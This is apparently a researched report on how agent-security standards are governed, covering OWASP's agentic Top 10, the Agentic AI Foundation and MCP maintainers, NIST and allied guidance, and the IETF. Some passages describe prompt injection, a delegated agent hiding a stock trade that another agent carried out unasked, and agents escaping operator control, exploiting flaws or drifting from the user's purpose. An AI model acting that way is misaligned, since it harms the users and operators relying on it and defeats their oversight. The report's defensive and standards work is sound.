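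The taxonomy lists its contributors and most of their employers. Some work for companies that sell security, including Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Trend Micro and Zenity. Others work for likely buyers, such as Commerzbank, Hilton, Lyft and the Bank of Montreal. According to Sotiropoulos, the consultation on the Top 10 also included NIST, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's financial regulator, JPMorgan and Airbus.

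An expert board of eleven reviewed the result. The board included Apostol Vassilev of NIST and two researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for AI research. Six of the eleven worked for technology or security vendors: two for Microsoft, and one each for Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Oracle and Zenity. The press release also describes the European Commission as represented, but the launch post names an adviser to the EU and no Commission employees.

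Sotiropoulos describes the agentic list as a combination of real incidents and expert views. The 2026 LLM list uses an explicit formula, in which a vote among practitioners counted for about 75% of the ranking and incident data for the rest. Cyber Security News reports that the list's team gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

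With those weights, voters' opinions can easily override the incident record. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, kept first place despite few recorded cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The voters may be right, since incident databases miss attacks that nobody noticed or reported. The votes and the incident record largely agree on Excessive Agency. Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer and one of the agentic list's reviewers, said in OWASP's announcement that no other risk shows a clearer match between expert judgment and the record.

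### How an entry reaches products and audits

Uptake is most clearly documented in vendors' products. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* maps the ten entries to the controls in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. According to Sotiropoulos and colleagues, by the time of the launch, Amazon and Microsoft products referred to the taxonomy or had built it in, and a safety framework from the chipmaker NVIDIA drew heavily on OWASP's threat modeling guide. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production.

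CyberSaint, which sells compliance software, reports that security teams use OWASP's lists to test AI systems, choose controls and document risks for auditors and boards. Sotiropoulos plans to map the agentic list to AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying agents. The 2026 LLM list is mapped to CWE, the catalog of software weaknesses that many scanners use to label what they find, so a scanner's report can be sorted under OWASP's headings with little extra work.

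The agentic Top 10 is linked to government guidance partly through Sotiropoulos, who wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI cybersecurity. That guide became part of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body. The code dates from January 2025, so it can't have drawn on the agentic Top 10, but a year later he listed an addendum on agents as in progress. NIST, which supplied a reviewer, has been writing its own control overlays. The card networks made OWASP's earlier work a condition in contracts, but none of the adopters named at the launch had done the same with the agentic list.

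### Vendors on both sides of the list

Security companies have an interest in what such a list contains. Palo Alto Networks (2025) described itself as an official sponsor of the agent initiative, and one of its employees was a core contributor to the taxonomy. After the launch, the company told customers in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* that its products covered all ten risks. Zenity, which sells security for agents, supplied two core contributors as well as Bargury. OWASP publishes a directory of AI security products, and its September announcement of the new LLM list included praise from several sponsors.

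OWASP states that the project is vendor neutral and that sponsors receive no "special governance considerations". Their money helps with running costs and earns them public recognition. The documents are free to copy and adapt, drafts go out for comment, and the LLM list now uses incident data as a partial check on the vote. These safeguards deal better with sponsorship than with employment, because a company can influence the text through its staff without paying OWASP anything.

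The controls for permissions show little sign of this influence. A developer can set up short-lived tokens, narrow scopes and separate identities with existing software, and security buyers would probably have asked for them too. The influence is easier to suspect in the taxonomy's advice on monitoring. The taxonomy recommends monitoring in some form for nearly all seventeen threats, and vendors sell it as a continuing service. But monitoring is also sensible when nobody can reliably stop a model from being fooled, so the recommendation alone doesn't prove bias.

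### The Cloud Security Alliance and the Coalition for Secure AI

The Cloud Security Alliance is a nonprofit membership group that publishes security guidance and keeps a registry in which cloud providers document their controls. *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, an article by Kolhe on the alliance's site, covers delegation between agents. In one attack it describes, a secondary agent hid a stock trade in a routine reply, and the agent that had delegated to it carried out the trade without asking anyone. Kolhe recommends scoped permissions together with "cryptographic lineage", a verifiable record of how authority passed down the chain. The alliance's work overlaps with OWASP's. Ken Huang, a core contributor to OWASP's taxonomy, lists the alliance as an affiliation, and the taxonomy refers readers to MAESTRO, a threat-modeling method he published through the alliance.

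The Coalition for Secure AI has closer ties to the companies that build the models. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic helped found it in July 2024, and OASIS, a long-established standards consortium, hosts it. The coalition produces guidance and open-source tools for securing AI systems. It too shares people with OWASP. Matt Saner of Amazon Web Services, who reviewed the agentic Top 10, also holds an elected seat on the coalition's board.

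## The Linux Foundation takes over the protocols, from December 2025

On December 9, 2025, the day OWASP published its Top 10 for agents, Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects such as the Linux operating system. The Linux Foundation put MCP in a new organization, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), and moved Google's A2A there in August 2026. MCP now has a neutral owner, but two Anthropic employees still make the final decisions on its text.

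### Three founding projects

The AAIF's three co-founders each contributed one project, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Anthropic contributed MCP. Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, contributed goose, open-source software for building and running agents on a user's own machine. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for writing instructions to coding agents in a text file. More than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted AGENTS.md. MCP is the only one of the three that sets rules for authorization between companies.

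The AAIF is legally a directed fund, meaning members pay into a common budget and a board decides how to spend it. It has since taken in other projects, including agentgateway, which sits between agents and the systems they call and can apply a company's policies to the traffic.

### Members and fees

Companies pay to join, and the fee determines how much say they get. The table combines the Agentic AI Foundation's published fees and benefits with the committee rules described in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026).

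| Tier | Dues for existing Linux Foundation members | Role in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000; all eight places taken | A board seat and a technical committee seat for each company |
| Gold | $200,000 | One shared board seat, filled by election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people to some committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

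Companies new to the Linux Foundation pay $5,000 to $20,000 more. The eight Platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) listed 49 members in its launch announcement. On February 24, 2026, it added 97 more, bringing the total to 146. The new Gold members included JPMorgan Chase, American Express and Huawei. The AAIF reported 247 members in August, though it said 21 of the 57 organizations that joined in the preceding quarter were non-voting associates. It told Axios that it had started with fewer than 40 members (*Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026), which doesn't match its launch list.

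Gold members get much less influence for their money. At list prices, the 36 Gold members as of late February would owe a total of $7.2 million. The Platinum members would owe $2.8 million but have eight times as many board seats.

### What the board and the technical committee decide

David Nalley, who runs developer experience at AWS, became chair of the governing board in February. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed seven other people in July 2026, from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify. Shopify's Zhong Wu represents the Gold members. Nobody from Block was on the list, although Manik Surtani, Block's head of open source at the launch, is now the AAIF's chief technology officer.

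The board controls the budget, member recruitment and the approval of new projects, according to the December announcement from Model Context Protocol (2025). The budget supports the AAIF's conference program, which covered ten cities in 2026. One member, Obot.ai, donated the MCP Dev Summit series.

MCP belongs to LF Projects, LLC, a Linux Foundation company that sets the rules for using its projects' trademarks, so the board does not control the MCP name. Contributors keep the copyright in what they write but must normally release code and specification text under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone copy and modify the material.

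The technical committee writes the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. It meets every two weeks, and anyone can watch, but only the Platinum companies have seats. The board has also set up seven working groups, on subjects such as agentic commerce and security. The one on identity and trust covers how agents can act autonomously while keeping a human in the loop, which comes close to the subject of permission standards. The groups send proposals to the board and the technical committee, but neither body can change MCP, because each project controls its own technical direction.

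### Who can change MCP

MCP has had formal governance rules since July 2025, five months before the transfer. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project, such as a software library. Core Maintainers decide what enters the specification. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove Core Maintainers. The project gives them the title "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a half-joking term common in open source. Seats belong to individuals, and none are reserved for any company. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) says this is partly to prevent capture by a single organization.

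Suppose an airline wanted MCP to carry a spending limit, so that it could check the traveler's $600 itself. Its engineer would need a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), and Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out the route:

1. She takes the idea to the MCP working group for that area, which must agree to sponsor it. The Core Maintainers can sponsor a proposal themselves but rarely do. Without a sponsor, they close it after 180 days, though she may revive it later.
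2. She builds a prototype that reviewers can run. A design document alone is not enough.
3. The person acting for the sponsoring group puts the proposal on the Core Maintainers' agenda. They meet every two weeks and can accept it, reject it or return it with comments. Community support counts, and so does fit with the project's roadmap.
4. After acceptance, she writes the specification text and finishes a working implementation. If the change affects how the protocol behaves, someone must also supply an automated test that covers each MUST and SHOULD.
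5. The sponsor's representative checks all this and marks the proposal final. A maintainer can then merge it into the specification.

None of these steps requires paying AAIF dues, but only Members may open a change request on the specification's repository. Members here are individual contributors, not the companies that pay the AAIF. To become one, the engineer would need to make several contributions over two or three months and have the backing of either one Core or Lead Maintainer, or two Members or Maintainers from different organizations. Until then, the sponsor or a working group leader has to open the request on her behalf.

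The Model Context Protocol's Core Maintainers have administrator access to every repository, so they could merge a change on their own. But under the project's governance rules, they are supposed to use the same process as outsiders.

### One proposal, from March to May 2026

For example, on March 25, 2026, *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) proposed the rule on issuer names, which protects agents against mix-up attacks. Paul Carleton of Anthropic sponsored the proposal. One maintainer's sponsorship was enough at the time, and the requirement for a working group's backing came later.

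The Core Maintainers accepted the proposal on May 5, after 41 days, and it entered the specification on May 17. The Model Context Protocol roster from that period lists nine Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers. Four of the nine worked for Anthropic: Carleton himself, David Soria Parra, Den Delimarsky and Peter Alexander. Caitie McCaffrey worked for Microsoft, Kurtis Van Gent for Google, Clare Liguori for AWS and Nick Cooper for OpenAI. The ninth, Nick Aldridge, has since stepped down. Anthropic's employees could not have formed a majority alone, but two of them, Soria Parra and Delimarsky, could have vetoed the result.

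An earlier proposal followed much the same path before the transfer. In July 2025, *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposed the registration method that MCP adopted that November. Aaron Parecki of Okta was also an author of the IETF draft that the method relied on. Carleton and Parecki acknowledged that the draft might still change and that few services apart from the social network Bluesky had implemented it. In both cases the main participants were an Anthropic engineer and an identity specialist or other contributor who wanted a particular fix, so the change of owner made little visible difference to how authorization rules entered the protocol.

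### The maintainers before and after

The list of Core Maintainers has changed considerably since the transfer. The table shows the group in early December 2026. The dates come from the project's announcements, including *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and an April post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Person | Employer | Role | In the group at the transfer? |
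|---|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Anthropic | Lead | Yes, as Lead |
| Den Delimarsky | Anthropic | Lead | Yes, as Core |
| Paul Carleton | Anthropic | Core | Yes |
| Nick Cooper | OpenAI | Core | Yes |
| Peter Alexander | Anthropic | Core | Joined January 2026 |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Microsoft | Core | Joined January 2026 |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Google | Core | Joined January 2026 |
| Clare Liguori | AWS | Core | Joined April 2026 |

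Those who have left include Justin Spahr-Summers, who invented and led MCP with Soria Parra, and Inna Harper and Basil Hosmer, who helped shape it from its early days.

Three of the four newcomers work for Anthropic's competitors or cloud partners. Half the group now comes from outside Anthropic, which gives other companies influence over ordinary votes. Google's Van Gent, for example, led the working group behind the July 2026 removal of sessions.

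Final authority has not moved, however, and still rests with two people. When Spahr-Summers's post needed filling, it went to Delimarsky, another Anthropic employee. He was well qualified, having co-written the authorization specification and introduced the rule that ties a token to one server. He had also worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic. Because a seat belongs to the person, a company can gain one by hiring a maintainer, which weakens the protection that individual membership is supposed to give.

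### A2A moves twice

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, two months after launching it and before the AAIF existed. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as Google's partners in the new project. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A that August.

When MCP followed in December, it went to the AAIF, so the Linux Foundation hosted the two best-known agent protocols separately for about eight months. A2A became a hosted project of the AAIF on August 17, 2026, as the Agentic AI Foundation announced in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). By then A2A had more than 150 supporting organizations and a stable first version. Huawei was using it between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat was adding support for calls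 and messages that an assistant starts.

The move puts A2A under the same budget and conference program as MCP but does not merge the two. In its announcement, the AAIF describes its projects as "governed in the same way", which is true only in the broad sense that they share a host and a policy of technical independence. MCP's maintainers have no authority over A2A. Any decision to give A2A a standard format for limits such as "search for fares but don't buy" is therefore separate from decisions about MCP.

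### The case for a neutral owner

If a company builds on a rival's protocol, the rival may change the terms once it is too late to switch. Microsoft, for instance, would have had reason to worry if Anthropic alone had controlled the MCP name and the license for future versions. At the launch, Swami Sivasubramanian of AWS argued that a vendor-neutral home would let developers "invest confidently" in the protocol. The AAIF makes a similar argument about A2A, whose supporters include direct competitors.

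ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP before Anthropic gave it away, so neutral ownership was evidently not necessary for adoption. It may have mattered more for attracting maintainers from other companies. Engineers from Microsoft, Google and AWS joined the Core Maintainers within four months, but they were already active in the project and might have joined anyway.

Nalley credits the neutral structure with making it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to work together on MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and dashboards inside a conversation. The extension came out in January 2026, but the Model Context Protocol index of proposals dates it to November 21, 2025, eighteen days before the transfer. The companies may have known by then that the transfer was coming, but they had clearly begun to cooperate before it took place.

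### Too early, too expensive, too little changed

MCP was thirteen months old at the transfer, and its maintainers had revised the login rules only two weeks before. They kept changing the protocol afterward, although a foundation's backing can make an unfinished design look settled and discourage anyone from proposing a better one. In July 2026 they removed sessions and deprecated a registration method they had once recommended. The AAIF thinks projects should join even sooner, and it has added a "Sandbox" stage for young ones because governance is hard to add later.

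The fees drew criticism within a day. On a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list, Melvin Carvalho wrote that the AAIF looked like "a pay for access model". Joshua Cornejo, who had pointed him to the new foundation, replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, mostly to pay their staff. That is a fair defense of charging fees, but it doesn't explain why the members that pay the most should fill the technical committee. The AAIF's recruiting also invites suspicion, because the Linux Foundation's May 2026 press release, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, promises that members can "directly shape emerging standards".

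For MCP, that promise is exaggerated, because no membership tier comes with a vote on the specification. Yet all eight Core Maintainers work for Platinum members, probably because these companies can afford both the dues and engineers who spend much of their time on a protocol. An independent developer can in principle become a Core Maintainer without paying anything, but would need an income while working on the protocol.

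The last objection is that the people in charge stayed the same. The project itself said that "for MCP little changes." There is a good argument for keeping them, since companies were already running MCP in production and an inexperienced committee could have broken their systems. The Linux Foundation also gained one real check, because any change to MCP's governance rules now needs approval from LF Projects as well as two-thirds of the Core Maintainers. There are eight Core Maintainers, so a change needs six votes, and the four who work at Anthropic would need at least two others to agree.

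But only a Lead Maintainer can propose such a change, so the other six Core Maintainers could not remove the leads' veto even if they all agreed. The leads can also remove any of the six. The main recourse for those six would be to copy the specification, which its license allows, and continue developing it under another name.

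## NIST and other public bodies, 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent 2026 asking how companies should control agents and advising them to use permission standards that already exist. In November it was still planning its main project on agent identity, nine months after proposing it. Its guidance on agents is voluntary, but NIST's advice tends to become contract terms.

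### How NIST's advice becomes compulsory

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and cannot fine a company for ignoring its guidance, but some of its documents bind federal agencies. One covers the hardware and software that encrypt data, so a company must get its encryption product tested before selling it to an agency. Another requires agencies to choose protections from SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls, and auditors review each agency's security program every year. FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use, bases its requirements on the same catalog.

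Most other NIST publications are only advice until a buyer or regulator adopts them, as the Defense Department did with NIST's publication on sensitive information. In late February, TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, predicted that NIST's definitions for agents would "harden into compliance language, procurement requirements" and product categories. That is plausible, but it depends on where NIST publishes the definitions, because a new control in SP 800-53 would affect many suppliers and a blog post might affect none.

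### January and February: a request, an initiative and a concept paper

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) issued a request for information about securing agents in January, with replies due by March 9. According to TinyFish, the request covered only systems whose autonomous actions change something outside themselves. That would include a program that buys a ticket but not one that only compares fares. CAISI asked how to test whether an agent stays within its authorized scope, how to undo what it has done, and which kinds of human oversight work in practice.

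On February 17, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourages community-run open-source protocols, and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. The initiative leaves the drafting of standards and protocols to companies and open-source projects, so NIST was not setting out to write a competitor to MCP.

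Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), had already made a more specific proposal. The NCCoE builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. On February 5 it began taking comments on a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes building such an example for agents, using existing standards wherever possible.

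| Standard under consideration | What it does | How a company might use it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | Give the agent one way to reach many company systems |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1, with extensions | Issues tokens that carry permissions | Limit what the agent may do in each system |
| OpenID Connect | Passes on proof that a user has signed in | Show which employee the agent is working for |
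| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Give running programs cryptographic identities | Recognize the agent without a shared password |
| SCIM | Creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | Close all the agent's accounts when the company retires it |
| Next Generation Access Control | Decides access from the attributes of users and data | Change the agent's rights when circumstances change |

NIST would also apply its own guidelines on digital identity, token protection, and zero trust, the principle that a system should check every request, even one from inside the company network.

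The project would cover only agents used inside organizations. Booth and colleagues suggest three cases: office assistants that manage calendars and draft documents, agents that analyze security data and sometimes act on it, and agents that write and release software. They leave out external agents from untrusted sources, at least at first. If the traveler's employer ran her agent, it could learn from the project how to limit the agent's access to her work calendar, but the airline would still have no guidance on whether to trust the agent.

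Starting with agents that work inside one company is practical because the company controls both the agent and the systems it uses, so NIST can reproduce the whole arrangement in a laboratory. But South's paper for the OpenID Foundation found that OAuth already works fairly well in this setting. The harder problems, which arise when an agent crosses company boundaries, would have to wait for a later phase.

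### What the concept paper leaves open

The paper contains far more questions than recommendations. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. A fixed identity makes it easier to trace the agent's past actions. An identity that expires with the task gives a thief less time to misuse its credentials, but the company then needs another way to connect that task to the agent's earlier work.

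They also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. One possible answer is to update the agent's permissions as it works, but a company then has to decide which changes are automatic and which need approval.

Another question, raised by Booth and colleagues, is how a system could judge whether a user may see information that becomes sensitive only when an agent combines it. An employee might be allowed to see a list of meeting rooms, some flight bookings and a few calendar entries. From these, her agent could work out that two companies are discussing a merger, which she isn't allowed to know, even though every request passed its own permission check.

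On delegation, they ask how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action and convey what it intends to do, and how a company can link an approval to the person who gave it. That link matters because MCP lets a server send the user a question but has no standard way to prove that a person answered. They also ask how to keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and how to limit the damage after an attacker has slipped instructions into an agent's prompt.

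### More than 600 responses

The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk by one of its authors (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Many organizations also answered CAISI's separate request. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes one joint response in which two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, gave the perspective of companies already using agents for security.

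The OpenID Foundation (2026) responded to CAISI through the same community group that produced South's paper. Its members warned that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. For example, companies may assume that they can approve one exact action even though their installed software recognizes only broad scopes.

Several commenters sell products that the project could feature or make more attractive. SpruceID (2026), which makes software for digital credentials, sensibly advised separating an agent's lasting identity from permissions that expire with a task or session. In a blog post about its comments, SpruceID also complained that OAuth delegation requires human approval for each interaction. That is an overstatement, since an agent with a refresh token can work for months after a single approval. 1Password, a password manager company, argued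 that an agent's authorization must adapt in real time as its behavior changes. Khoury and Cerda, writing for the voice security firm Pindrop, asked for practical guidance on implementation in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*.

Others wanted the project to cover more. *Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper* describes more than 40 autonomous agents with persistent identities on the network behind Bluesky, where no employer controls both the agent and the services around it. It asks NIST to consider decentralized identity standards, under which no single company has to issue every identity. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes a fourth test case, in which an agent would need a certificate of safe behavior before it could act in sensitive settings, and insurers could use the certificate to set prices. An airline would learn more from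 a certificate than from an identity alone, but someone would first need a reliable test of how the agent behaves.

NIST has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project does not yet have a draft description. NIST took the topics of an August blog post from the comments and from its other discussions with industry, which is the clearest sign that the comments influenced the agency. With so many contributors, it is hard to tell whether any one of them changed NIST's position.

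### Control overlays and token guidance

NIST is also adapting SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls, for AI. In August 2025, it proposed five AI overlays, each explaining how to apply controls from the catalog to a particular kind of system. One covers single agents, and another covers groups of agents that work together. The catalog already requires least privilege, but an overlay could explain what that means for a program that chooses its own next step.

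Overlays may eventually matter more than the NCCoE's guide. Agencies and their auditors already use SP 800-53, so they could add an agent overlay to existing security plans and ask suppliers to meet it. The NCCoE's guide will show one way to build a system with products on the market, and a company can choose another.

On September 15, NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, one of the documents it had promised in the concept paper to apply. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines are for federal agencies and cloud providers and cover how systems issue, check and revoke tokens when people use single sign-on or programs call each other. An agent's token can leak in the same ways as any other program's, so the advice is useful for agents even though NIST wrote it for cloud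 systems generally.

### Old mistakes in new software

In NIST's *Back to the Future*, published on August 27, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies are repeating security mistakes that specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate. They identify five:

- **Sharing credentials.** Instead of borrowing a user's password, an agent should have its own identifier and credentials, linked to the user or system that operates it.
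- **Using long-lived keys.** Developers often leave API keys in settings files and logs, where others can find them. The authors recommend short-lived tokens that work with only one service, and tokens tied to a cryptographic key.
- **Granting broad access.** An agent may try many routes to a goal, including some its user never expected. The post points to OAuth extensions that can describe a permission in more detail than a scope, and to work on narrowing authority as one agent delegates to another.
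- **Running agents in the user's own account.** A coding agent on an employee's laptop often has all her rights there and acts under her name. The authors suggest confining it to a container where it can run code without reaching everything else.
- **Relying too much on human approval.** The authors compare approval fatigue to an existing attack, in which someone floods a person with login prompts until she accepts one.

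The post names several newer specifications that the concept paper did not list individually. The paper's general reference to OAuth extensions already covered some of them, but others were additions, such as an OpenID Foundation interface for asking a separate system to decide on access. Fisher and Galluzzo also discuss consumers, whom the proposed project leaves out. They acknowledge that a business may struggle to distinguish a customer from her agent, and that the FIDO Alliance's work on giving agents their own way to sign in is at an early stage. They think people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

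They caution that even an agent with strictly limited access may gain more by finding a forgotten credential or exploiting a security flaw. They also suggest that there may not yet be a standard for human approval. One possible solution they mention is a "flight plan", a series of planned actions that a person reviews and approves together. At the start, the traveler could approve a search, one purchase under $600 and a calendar entry, and the agent would need to ask her again only if the plan changed.

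Readers of the post disagreed about how much this would solve. One objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Another observed that every authorization could be valid while the agent drifted from the user's original purpose, for example by finding a different route to the same goal. Hushmesh, a security company, argued that agents working across organizations need a new architecture, with cryptographic links between each agent, its authority and the people behind it. A vendor called his own product "remarkably NIST compliant" without saying which NIST document he meant, an early example of a vendor using NIST's name to promote a product that NIST had not certified.

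Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on October 27. According to the August post, it was to highlight "identity and authorization principles necessary for durable agentic design". Like the first post, it is part of NIST's preparation for the project and creates no legal duty.

### Advice from the security agencies

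Other public bodies published recommendations sooner. On May 1, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. In a passage quoted by TinyFish, the agencies say that until testing and standards improve, organizations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

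The agencies' advice on permissions is stricter than MCP's. According to TechInformed, they say operators should keep a registry of trusted agents, tie each identity to the roles it may perform, and refuse any agent or key not in the registry. They also say agents should identify themselves with certificates when they call each other. They recommend withdrawing extra privileges as soon as a sub-task ends, whereas MCP's procedure for adding scopes has no step for removing one.

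A registry works well for a hospital that knows which agents it runs. If an airline also required registration, it would turn away a customer's agent until someone registered it. That might be safer, but it would favor agents from large companies that airlines already know.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent escapes its operator's control. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, calls these agents "rogue", while the agencies describe them in more neutral terms. President Trump had ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence", as Dinner (2026) reported from NASA in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the term here does not mean a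 system far smarter than people. CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies add that companies deploying such agents may use them too. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The technical controls under preparation include several rules about permissions:

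- Give the agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires.
- Let agents communicate with each other only through intended channels.
- State the task's scope and any restrictions in the agent's instructions.
- Limit network access, preferably to a list of approved addresses, and route it through a monitored gateway.
- Build a way to block or stop the agent quickly.

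The agencies also want operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security flaws and faulty settings. This is much more pessimistic than OAuth's assumption that a client without a suitable token can't get access. It also explains why the agencies combine least privilege with monitoring and a shutdown mechanism. An instruction such as "don't spend more than $600" is useful, but it is the one rule in the list that depends on the model obeying it.

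NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. They give unauthorized financial transactions as a possible example. But if a hidden message on a website tricks a traveler's agent into buying an expensive ticket, the agencies treat the purchase as instructed by the attacker, so the trick would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. The same purchase could therefore be classified differently depending on whether the agent was deceived or overspent on its own. An operator may not know which happened until it examines the agent's records.

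These practices appear to be the "script" in Parnes (2026), *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December 3 TechRadar opinion piece that criticizes NIST's playbook for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask operators to create channels through which third parties can report an incident, and coordination with those parties is one of the ten practices. But because all ten are voluntary, a company whose systems an agent has broken into cannot use them to demand information. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it did not use that power here.

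The administration may also take a more direct role in this work. It was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report in The Information. They would answer to the White House's science policy director and national cyber director. The move would affect CAISSI, which issued the January request and launched the standards initiative. The NCCoE runs the agent identity project, so the project's technical staff could continue much as before, though NIST's priorities might still change.

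### The European route

Under the European Union's AI Act, a standard can gain a legal effect that NIST's agent documents lack. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards organizations, to write standards supporting the Act. Their joint committee drafts each standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to list the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

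Only a listed standard gives a high-risk system the presumption of conformity. A company may choose another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law, so companies have a strong reason to follow a listed standard. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can in some circumstances write "common specifications" with a similar effect.

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, but agent authorization was not one of them. The standards could still affect it indirectly, because the Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override or stop it. A bank that uses an agent to assess loan applicants would need to build in that ability, and a standard on oversight might specify how. The presumption would probably not help with the traveler's agent, because booking flights is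 not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

International standards can help companies organize their controls but often leave each company to set the permissions itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organization, and independent auditors can certify that a company meets them. The standard covers areas such as responsibilities and risk assessments but doesn't specify what an access token should contain. A bank could therefore be certified and still give its agents a shared API key, provided its auditors accepted how it had assessed and managed the risk.

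## The IETF decides what to take on, 2026

Between November 2025 and November 2026, engineers brought the IETF several proposals for work on AI agents. The IETF set up a working group on how to find agents, but left the question of what agents may do mainly to two existing groups, OAuth and WIMSE. The audience at the Vienna meeting in July strongly supported the broadest proposal, agentproto, but rejected its scope by more than three to one.

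### From a draft to a standard

Companies cannot join the IETF or vote in it. People take part as individuals, although their employers usually pay for their time. A new idea normally passes through six stages:

1. **Individual draft.** Someone submits an Internet-Draft. It expires after six months unless the authors renew it, and the standard notice in drafts such as *AIPF* (2026), a proposed framework for agent protocols, tells readers to cite it only as "work in progress".
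2. **BoF.** If no existing group covers the topic, its supporters request a "birds of a feather" session. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), a committee of the directors who oversee the IETF's technical areas, approves or declines the request. The IETF (2026) distinguishes sessions that aim to form a working group from those that only explore a problem.
3. **Charter.** The IESG publishes a proposed charter for comment and then decides whether to create the group. The charter sets the group's scope and lists the documents it should produce.
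4. **Adoption.** The working group takes on a draft as its starting point. From then on the group controls the text, and the draft gets a new name that includes the group's.
5. **Rough consensus.** The group revises the text until its chairs judge that it has dealt with the serious objections. They may ask for a show of hands, but they are not supposed to count votes, and they confirm the result on the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can object.
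6. **Review.** The IESG asks the whole IETF for comments and then ballots. A single area director can hold up a document until the group resolves a problem. After approval, the text becomes an RFC.

A draft that fits an existing group's charter can skip the second and third stages. AIMS, a draft on agent identity and permission, skipped both this way.

### Montreal and Shenzhen

Work on AI agents reached the IETF through side meetings, which anyone can organize during an IETF week and which have no official standing. Jonathan Rosenberg, a co-author of the SIP protocol for internet calls, helped run one in Montreal in November 2025. According to the IETF's blog post, 125 people attended in person and about as many joined online. The IESG created a mailing list, agent2agent, for the topic.

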